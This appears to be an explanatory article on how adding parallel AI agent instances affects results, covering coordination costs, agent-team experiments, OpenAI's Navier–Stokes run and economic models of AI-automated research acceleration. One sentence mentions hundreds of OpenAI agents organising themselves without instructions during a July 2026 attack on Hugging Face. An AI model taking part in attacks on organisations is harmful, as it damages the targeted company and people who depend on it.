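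Lattner also thinks AI is taking over rewriting and translating existing programs. A port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, reportedly took about 50 workflows and 11 days in July 2026. A port is easier to check than a new program because developers can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results, much as Carlini did with GCC. The 50 workflows can't be compared directly with Carlini's 16 agents, since one workflow can involve several agents.

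### Agents trained to work together

In all of these arrangements, a programmer decides in advance how the instances will cooperate. OpenAI has begun to train models to work that out for themselves, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which cites interviews with Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent reasoning there. The company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Presumably each agent's training depends partly on how well the group does.

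At its developer conference in 2025, OpenAI still presented multi-agent AI as a strict hierarchy. For example, a programmer might assign one agent to plan, a second to write and a third to review, whether or not the task suits that division. Brown had already said in June 2025 that researchers were relying on methods that needed too much human guidance and wouldn't scale. Agents trained together can choose a structure after they have seen the task, and change it later. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so without instructions in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

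Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He attributes the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful. He has given few details of the training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agents' teamwork comes from practice with other agents and how much from the models being more capable.

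### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's largest reported run combined free messaging with substantial human direction. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that the flow always stays smooth, and C and D are that it can break down.

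On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, of which this is one, and on a few other problems. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and assigned A and B to different groups from C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

One group of nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. That left at most about 38 of the run's 88 hours for this concentrated effort. The staff told groups to try different approaches and later used the coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas for new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts. During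 the run, OpenAI also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer.

OpenAI chose the problem partly because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved another version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

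OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The unreleased model may cost more or less to run than Astra, and neither figure includes the tokens the agents read.

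Nobody knows whether the run needed so many agents. Brown said he had no evidence that it did, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't tested this, because running thousands of agents is expensive.

The proof is probably correct but has not been fully checked. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean version that GPT-6 Astra helped write and verify. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and people have to check that this statement matches the real problem. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the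 claim that OpenAI solved the problem but not the argument in the paper, which mathematicians still have to check.

OpenAI's solution also depends on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a breakdown without such a force, which is a stronger result according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In the following days, nobody outside their team had reported confirming that their Lean code states the right problem, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

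### What coordination costs

If *n* agents each send *m* messages and everybody reads everything, the agents write *nm* messages but read *n*(*n* − 1)*m*, so ten times as many agents do about a hundred times as much reading. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each if there were 10,000 of them. Suppose a message averages 100 tokens. If every agent had read every message, each would have read 270 million tokens and the whole group 2.7 trillion, about twenty times as much as it wrote in total, so the agents can hardly have worked that way. If each message had gone to only 100 agents, the group would have read 27 billion tokens, about a fifth of what it wrote, but some agents might have missed messages they needed.

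Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens on average, far more than current models can keep in their context. Long runs therefore depend on summaries and shared files, and an agent that starts with an empty context has to spend time reading them. Carlini told his agents to keep extensive notes for this reason. But notes can be too long. OpenAI tried putting all the guidance for its coding agents into one large file. This failed, and OpenAI now advises giving them "a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual".

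Agents duplicate more work when there are fewer separate tasks. If 16 agents choose at random among 200 failing tests, they will work on about 15 different ones. With 20 tests left, they will work on only about 11, and with a single test, 15 of the 16 agents are unnecessary. A system of claims like Carlini's prevents most duplication while there are enough tasks to go round. It can't create more tasks, so Carlini used a test with GCC to do that.

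Even when two agents edit different lines, their changes can each pass every test and still break the program when merged, so a careful developer tests each change together with all the earlier ones. If each round of testing takes ten minutes and covers one change, the repository can accept 144 changes a day. That is plenty for 16 agents, but merging one change from each of 10,000 agents would take about ten weeks. Testing many changes together is faster, but when a test fails, somebody has to find out which change caused it.

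Understanding AI also warns that groups of agents may be prone to groupthink. Instances of one model tend to accept the same arguments, so when one agent shares a mistaken idea, the others may accept it too, and their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Keeping groups apart, as OpenAI did at first, protects unusual ideas, but several groups may then spend days on an approach that another has already found hopeless.

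## What is gained by adding more instances

A developer with spare chips can run extra instances to finish a job sooner, complete more separate jobs, or attempt a problem that fewer instances would never solve. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but that on harder problems the gains shrink quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. He finds it hard to imagine even a billion copies of today's models making one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems.

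Twice as many instances can do twice as many separate jobs, as long as there is enough work. The gain from each added instance starts to fall when many instances contribute to a single result.

### Finishing one job sooner

Most jobs contain some steps that have to wait for others. Amdahl's law describes how this limits the speedup from adding instances. If *N* instances can split a share *p* of the work evenly and the rest can't be split, they finish the job 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times as fast as one instance would. Suppose *p* is 95% and the job would take one instance 100 hours. A hundred instances would finish in just under six hours, and 10,000 in just over five. No number of instances can finish the job more than 20 times as fast as one, because the 5% that can't be split still takes five hours.

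The law leaves out the effort of dividing and recombining the work, so a real team will usually do worse than it predicts. But better tools can make more of a job divisible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of them could double it in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Carlini's test with an established compiler similarly helped his 16 agents by giving each a different bug to look for.

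*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates jobs as networks of steps, where a step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. Whenever an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time for the job. If a job has 100 one-hour steps and its longest chain has 20 steps, it takes at least 20 hours however many agents work on it, so they can be at most five times as fast as one agent.

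Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the largest improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. When the agents had only two hours, 100 did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. This is good evidence for Naam's view that extra agents mainly save time, although the results come from the company that sells the model.

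Teams don't always save time either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than a single agent, but cost more and took longer. A lead agent has to explain the work to its helpers and check what they return, which on a short job can take longer than doing the work itself.

Adding agents can also make the same product more expensive. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents developed web applications, the number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. The paper treats eight as the efficient size, but total token use kept rising as agents were added, so a developer who cares about cost has little reason to choose eight over four unless the larger team is faster or writes better software.

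### The parallelisation exponent

Economists usually describe these falling returns with an exponent instead of a fixed ceiling. If *N* workers together do *N^λ* times the work of one, *λ* is the parallelisation exponent. When *λ* is 1, doubling the workers doubles the work. At 0.5, 100,000 workers achieve as much as about 316 would if they didn't get in each other's way, and at 0.75 they achieve as much as about 5,600 would.

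Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates the exponent for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents at 0.5 to 0.7, according to Understanding AI. He notes that this is close to economists' estimates for human teams. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred agents finish a job ten times as fast as one agent but use ten times as many agent-hours. At 0.7, they finish 25 times as fast and use four times as many agent-hours.

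An exponent estimated from small groups may not hold for large ones. In the Amdahl example, 100 instances work 16.8 times as fast as one, which matches an exponent of 0.61, well within Ord's range. With that exponent, 100,000 instances would be more than a thousand times as fast as one, but Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 20. A single measurement at 100 agents is consistent with both, so it is not enough to predict the speedup at 100,000.

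### Repeated attempts

Instances can also make separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, which is useful provided there is a test to identify it. Adding instances does not help if each attempt has no chance of success.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a DeepSeek model on real bugs in public software projects. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%, fewer than the weaker DeepSeek model fixed with 250 attempts.

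The model still failed to fix 44% of the faults after 250 attempts at each. If it had had a 15.9% chance per attempt on every fault, it would have fixed practically all of them, so its chance on many of the 44% must have been well below 1%, or zero. Repeated attempts help most on problems the model already solves occasionally, so its average success rate is a poor guide to what they will achieve.

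Other tasks have a score instead of a pass mark. If the task is to write a fast program, for example, the developer keeps the fastest attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models this case. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts will score about *μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*) when *N* is large. This grows very slowly with *N*. The expected best of 10 attempts is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 gains only a little more than going from 10 to 100.

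### Votes and shared errors

Often no test can identify the best answer, so a developer has to take a vote or an average, which works well if the instances make different mistakes. If any two instances' errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging *N* answers reduces random error only as much as averaging *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent answers would. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and a million are still equivalent to only about 10. At 0.5, any number of answers is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

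Copies of one model had the same training, so some correlation is unavoidable. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain. The formula also overstates the benefit of voting when most instances lean towards the same wrong answer, since adding votes then makes that answer more likely to win.

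Letting instances discuss their answers before deciding doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic ran a test in which four agents had to choose between options. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were known to only one or some of them. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent that received all the evidence was right nearly every time. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and nobody has explained why.

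Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested larger groups with a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guess. The best group size is probably specific to this game, but the camps may be a more general problem. Mixing models seems to help, since destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that teams of different models did better than teams of one model.

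The table applies these rules to larger numbers of instances. The columns for a single job give the gain over one instance.

| Instances | Separate jobs done | One job, 95% divisible | One job, exponent 0.5 | One job, exponent 0.75 | Independent votes at correlation 0.1 | Best attempt, standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 32 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
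| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 178 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 20.0 | 316 | 5,623 | 10.0 | 4.4 |

### Experiments at equal cost

Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and organisation on six benchmarks. They tested single agents and four kinds of team, with the same instructions, tools and total computation. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On searching the web, agents that exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game in which each step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

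Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, since there was less to gain and coordination still used tokens. By the study's measure, errors in the agents' work grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their results. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted explains only 37% of the variation in performance. It is better at choosing how to organise the agents, picking the best option for 87% of the configurations they had held back for testing.

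Teams and single agents had the same total computation, so each team member had fewer tokens than a single agent. The study therefore shows how to allocate a fixed amount of computation, but it is less informative for a developer with idle chips that is deciding whether to start more instances.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator. The team did no better when both used the same amount of computation. Even with two to three times as much, it succeeded on 73.9% of the tasks, the same as the single agent. The test is small, and its tasks may not contain much work that a team can divide.

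The software that runs a team of agents can determine whether the team beats a single agent. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a two-hour contest to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. A single agent got the program down to 1,333 cycles at a cost of $39. One swarm reached 1,127 cycles for $60, but another, running on less efficient software, cost $82 and reached only 1,366. A result about "swarms" may therefore depend more on the particular software than on the number of agents.

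### Experiments with more and more agents

Few experiments have varied the number of agents beyond a handful. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) used groups of 5, 18 and 48 agents to search for designs that strengthen an exotic electronic state. On the first of two physical models, the best score rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48. On the second, 5 agents scored 16.29 and 48 scored 16.05. There were too few runs to rule out a modest gain from the extra agents, but a large gain would probably have shown up in these results.

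Wang and colleagues ran the most informative test of how the number of agents affects results. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, attacking a web browser and turning a mathematical proof into code. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The researchers compared 100 agents working independently, as one team, and as ten separate teams of ten. Team members could post notes on a shared forum and had no manager.

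Adding more independent attempts soon stopped helping much. Fifty agents working separately achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. On all four tasks where the researchers tried a single team of 100 agents, it scored lower than a team of 64.

Ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, scoring 27% higher on average over all 12, and beat the team of 100 on all four tasks by 8% to 30%. On the mathematical proof, the best independent agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team 54.8. The statistical model explains this well. A team of ten has a higher average score than a single agent, and ten teams still provide enough attempts to benefit from luck, while a team of 100 gets only one.

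These figures are uncertain because the researchers ran only about 100 single agents and ten teams on each task. At a budget of 100 agents, each side's score is essentially the best result from one set of runs, and another set could give a different winner where the margin was small. The averages are more reliable. A team of ten had a higher average score than a single agent on all 12 tasks, and on eight it also beat the expected best of ten independent agents.

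Sharing discoveries seems to explain much of the benefit. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams worse. Giving one agent more time barely helped. On one task, a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, while two agents sharing notes for six hours raised the average by 5.4 points.

Many cheap instances can sometimes replace a few expensive ones. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. For the price of five Sol agents, Qwen teams got better results on four of eight tasks, so neither was clearly better. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped less on tasks that were easy for the model. By contrast, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* found the largest gains on easy tasks. The two results may be compatible, since a single agent can already reach the top score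 on some easy tasks, and even a team may fail on the hardest ones.

### Problems that no single agent solved

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against Naam's view. In its experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to work out the rules of each game. Agents in a team shared a log of their findings. They had to start with different approaches, and could adopt another agent's approach only if it had clearly better results.

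Teams of five agents completed 8.0% of the games, while five independent agents completed 2.2%. Matching a team of five would have taken 33 independent agents, and matching a team of three would have taken 13. The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but enough independent agents to match a team of five would have used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

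The single agent failed the game LP85 in all 64 trials, while teams of five completed it in 13 of 20 (65%). The single agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, the 95% upper confidence bound. But even at that rate, five independent agents would complete the game only 21% of the time, so communication must have made a large difference.

The benefit was concentrated in a few games. Teams of five completed only four of the 25 at least once, and on seven games they made slightly less progress on average than independent agents. Independent agents also did better when they had few tokens, because teams first had to use some to coordinate. On a set of terminal tasks without reliable signs of progress, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. The method seems to work when agents can tell whether a discovery is an improvement, so that only good ideas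 spread.

A better model can also make the team unnecessary. Park and colleagues deliberately chose a model for which the games were hard, and they note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily. Noam Brown, OpenAI's multi-agent researcher, also gave the model most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result, saying he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", according to Understanding AI.

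### How far the results can be extended

Naam mainly disputes the assumption that research output keeps pace with the number of AI researchers. He writes that in a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Expressed as powers of the amount of research labour, these assumptions have exponents of 1 and about 1.4, while Ord estimates 0.5 to 0.7 for current agents. Naam considers even a power law too generous for hard problems. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that each tenfold increase in agents adds at most a constant amount, and perhaps less each time.

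The experiments with independent attempts and with single large teams fit this description. But a benchmark score and a rate of research progress are different quantities, which weakens Naam's comparison. A score out of 100 has to flatten as it approaches 100, even if the agents keep improving. Going from 90 to 95 may also require solving much harder problems than going from 50 to 55. Naam's chart for a billion agents is more doubtful still, since it extrapolates from results for about a hundred agents by a factor of ten million. He acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and that the returns may change.

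One reason they might change is that most teams in these experiments used models with little or no training in teamwork. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training by training very small models in groups of four and rewarding the whole group when any member succeeded. The models decided when to send and read messages.

In one task, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. Those that had learned to communicate repeated nearly 50% less of each other's work and succeeded up to 9.4 percentage points more often than the same number of agents trained to work alone. In another task, each agent held one number and the group had to put the numbers in order. Groups twice as large as those in training solved over 25 times as many of these problems as the best alternative method did.

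The second task also shows why large groups need very reliable communication. If each message gets through and is used correctly 90% of the time, an agent that needs a number from every other member gets them all 73% of the time in a group of four, but only 21% of the time in a group of 16. In a group of 1,000, even 99.9% reliability would give it only a 37% chance of getting them all. Training can make communication more reliable, but Jha and colleagues tested groups of at most 16 agents, on tasks much simpler than research.

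Naam's critics can therefore cite evidence that training helps, but not yet that it helps groups of thousands of agents. Anthropic's results with Opus 5.5, a recent and far more capable model, still leveled off after ten agents when there was enough time.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring the progress each group makes in a fixed time. Starting every group from the same point would distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show whether they raise the number of agents that can usefully work at once.

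To test the reply to Naam, the researchers would also need two versions of one model, with and without training in teamwork, and several runs at each group size. They should include some problems that a single agent has repeatedly failed to solve, and give the groups different time limits. If small groups eventually solve everything that large ones do, the extra agents only save time. If 1,000 trained agents keep solving problems that 100 can't, however long the 100 work, Naam is wrong about the harder problems. OpenAI could run part of this test by giving the same problem to groups of 100 and 1,000 agents running its Navier–Stokes model.

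## How a large AI workforce could change the speed of AI research

Even if 100,000 AI researchers could work together without getting in each other's way, they would still need chips to test their ideas, because testing usually means training a model. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American developer will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The resulting speedup would depend on how far more thinking can make up for a limited number of experiments. The gain could also compound, because the research would improve the AI systems doing it.

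### Labour and experiment compute

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use two inputs: cognitive labour, *L*, which can come from people or AI instances, and research compute, *K*, the computing capacity available for experiments.

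The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. A developer that wants the same research output at the lowest cost will then raise its ratio of compute to labour by *σ* percent. If *σ* is the same at every quantity, research output is

*F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

and when *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F = K^γ · L^(1−γ)*. The number *γ* is compute's share. In the following examples it is one half, so that at the start 1% more labour adds as much output as 1% more compute. *K* and *L* both start at 1, and *K* stays there.

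At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of *K · L*. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the output, and ten thousand times the labour gives a hundred times. Each further gain takes far more labour, but output has no upper limit.

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes *F = 2KL / (K + L)*. A hundred times the labour now gives 1.98 times the output, and no amount of labour can more than double it, because the researchers have too few chips to test all their ideas.

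Giving compute and labour equal shares is only a convenient assumption. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If the elasticity of substitution is 1, this guess implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute and leaves 0.3 for labour, so a hundred times the labour would give only about four times the output.

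### How AI researchers and experiments compete for chips

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and development. If 300,000 AI instances doing research had shared that half, each would have had about 3 H100e for experiments. A training run on 32,000 H100s, like Meta's for Llama 4 Behemoth, would have required the combined shares of about 11,000 instances.

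The AI researchers also need chips to run on. At OpenAI, 300,000 instances of a top model would have taken between 12% and nearly 60% of the company's fleet. The low end is about a quarter of the half used for research, and the high end is more than that entire half.

Inference Magazine concludes that a developer should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than the best people's, because experiments make better use of the chips. This seems too strong. Suppose a developer has 1,000 human researchers and 870,000 H100e for research, and that research output depends equally on researchers and chips. Suppose also that an AI researcher does as much as a person and takes 2.5 H100e to run, or roughly one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One more researcher is then worth as much as 870 more H100e, so the first AI researchers would add far more to research than their chips would if used for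 experiments.

The elasticity determines how many more are worth running. At an elasticity of 1, the developer maximizes its research output by using half its research chips to run 174,000 AI researchers, which multiplies that output by about nine. At 0.5, the best number is about 17,000, on 5% of the chips, which multiplies output by 1.8. In the second case, the developer would have little use for hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, even if it could easily run them.

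### When progress accelerates by itself

Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, or better ones. But as researchers make the easier discoveries, the remaining ones usually take more work. Whitfill and Wu combine these effects in one equation:

*Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F^λ*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *Ȧ* is how fast it rises, and *θ* is a constant. The parallelisation exponent, *λ*, reduces the benefit of many researchers working at once. The exponent *φ* describes how past improvements affect the next ones. If *φ* is 1, a constant research output raises *A* by the same percentage every year. That percentage falls if *φ* is below 1, because ideas become harder to find.

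If AI can do everything a human researcher does and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. The growth of *A* speeds up only if the extra research output outweighs the greater difficulty of finding ideas. The table gives the condition for each elasticity when AI does nearly all the work and the shares are equal. The last column uses a *λ* of 0.6, near the middle of Toby Ord's estimates for groups of current agents.

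| Elasticity | Research output when *A* doubles | Condition for acceleration | Condition if *λ* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Approaches double | *φ* + *λ* > 1 | *φ* > 0.4 |
| Exactly 1 | Rises 1.4-fold | *φ* + *λ*/2 > 1 | *φ* > 0.7 |
| Below 1 | Hardly rises | *φ* > 1 | *φ* > 1 |

If *φ* is 0.5, for example, each doubling of *A* raises its growth rate by about 7% when the elasticity is well above 1, and lowers it by 13% when the elasticity is exactly 1. With an elasticity below 1, progress accelerates only if *φ* is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to produce explosive progress.

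Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that *φ*, which measures how much past discoveries speed up new ones, is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Historical studies of software, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also found that this effect is too weak to accelerate progress by itself. Any acceleration therefore has to come from the AI researchers.

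Progress in AI would not necessarily speed up if AI did all the research. In some models of research progress, it could even slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the number of researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain of acceleration, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

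The speed of research also depends on whether better software gives a developer more AI researchers or more capable ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately. More copies speed up only the tasks that AI can already do. If some necessary tasks still require people, those people limit the pace of research, and only more capable AI can reduce the number of such tasks. The model covers when AI can replace human thinking but leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips could still slow progress.

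Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, and his colleagues think a software-driven acceleration is plausible. They have also developed a general model of technologies that improve one another, and Cunningham and colleagues extend it. In one such loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, and these help produce better AI.

Loops like these can accelerate together even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose 1% better software makes software improve 0.6% faster and the chip stock grow 0.5% faster, while 1% more chips makes the chip stock grow 0.6% faster and software improve 0.5% faster. Neither loop would accelerate alone, because each figure is below 1%. But if software and chips both improve by 1%, both then grow 1.1% faster, which is just enough for acceleration. This would be slower than acceleration through software alone, because buying chips and building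 data centres takes much longer than changing software.

### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity *σ* at 2.58 from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years, and the more compute per employee the companies bought in response, the higher the estimate. With *σ* at 2.58 and equal shares, a hundred times the labour would give about 35 times the output.

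Their second model, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest AI models, gave the opposite result. Those AI models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

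Better algorithms do not remove this limit in the second model. They increase the effective size of both the experiments and the frontier model by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from 27 yearly observations of four companies, with partly guessed wages and staff numbers that include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. In the second model, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the estimate is supposed to show how companies changed that number as prices changed. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The first model has better data, but adding the size of the training runs changed its estimate more than it should have if the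 model were correct.

The one-third figure looks doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the ratio was off by a different factor in different years.

Controlled experiments could give better evidence. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill have called for them, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute. Since this is expensive, AI agents could replace the human staff in these experiments. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

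The survey would probably not settle much. With equal shares, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 47% at 2.58. Few managers could tell these increases apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, output would be 2, 10 and 35 times as high at the same elasticities, so an informative experiment has to vary the amount of labour by far more than twofold.

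### Smaller experiments and better choices

Researchers can test some ideas on models smaller than frontier models. If results from experiments a thousandth of the size carried over reliably to frontier models, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. An AI workforce could also put more effort into choosing and designing experiments, so that fewer chips went to poor ideas.

In the model of near-frontier experiments, a one-off gain of this kind speeds up research but does not make it keep accelerating. Research would keep accelerating only if AI researchers became steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, so that each improvement in software made still smaller experiments useful. This is possible, and is probably the best reply to the second estimate. It also depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones.

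Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. Some improvements therefore help mainly in large models, and a researcher who tests them only on small models may reject them.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals *min(A, T) · T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold. Raising *A* further adds nothing until the developer has more training compute, even if it has an unlimited supply of AI researchers running perfect small experiments.

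The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much researchers can achieve with modest experiments. According to The Decoder, participants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of human work. Most of that work went into ideas that failed. If the 16-hour rate held throughout, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's working time.

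METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to continue from an already highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions. The easier improvements had probably already been made, and the models may not have had good enough ideas for the rest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that help to pick apples but so far reach only the low ones. A shortage of chips is unlikely to be the main reason for the small contributions, because experiments in this contest need little compute.

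Amdahl's law also applies if AI speeds up one part of the work and leaves another unchanged. If a process uses half of all training compute and AI cuts that use to almost nothing, the total falls only by about half. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making inference more efficient, and less with new model architectures, where checking takes more. Research might then speed up for a while and slow down again as the unimproved parts came to make up most of the remaining work.

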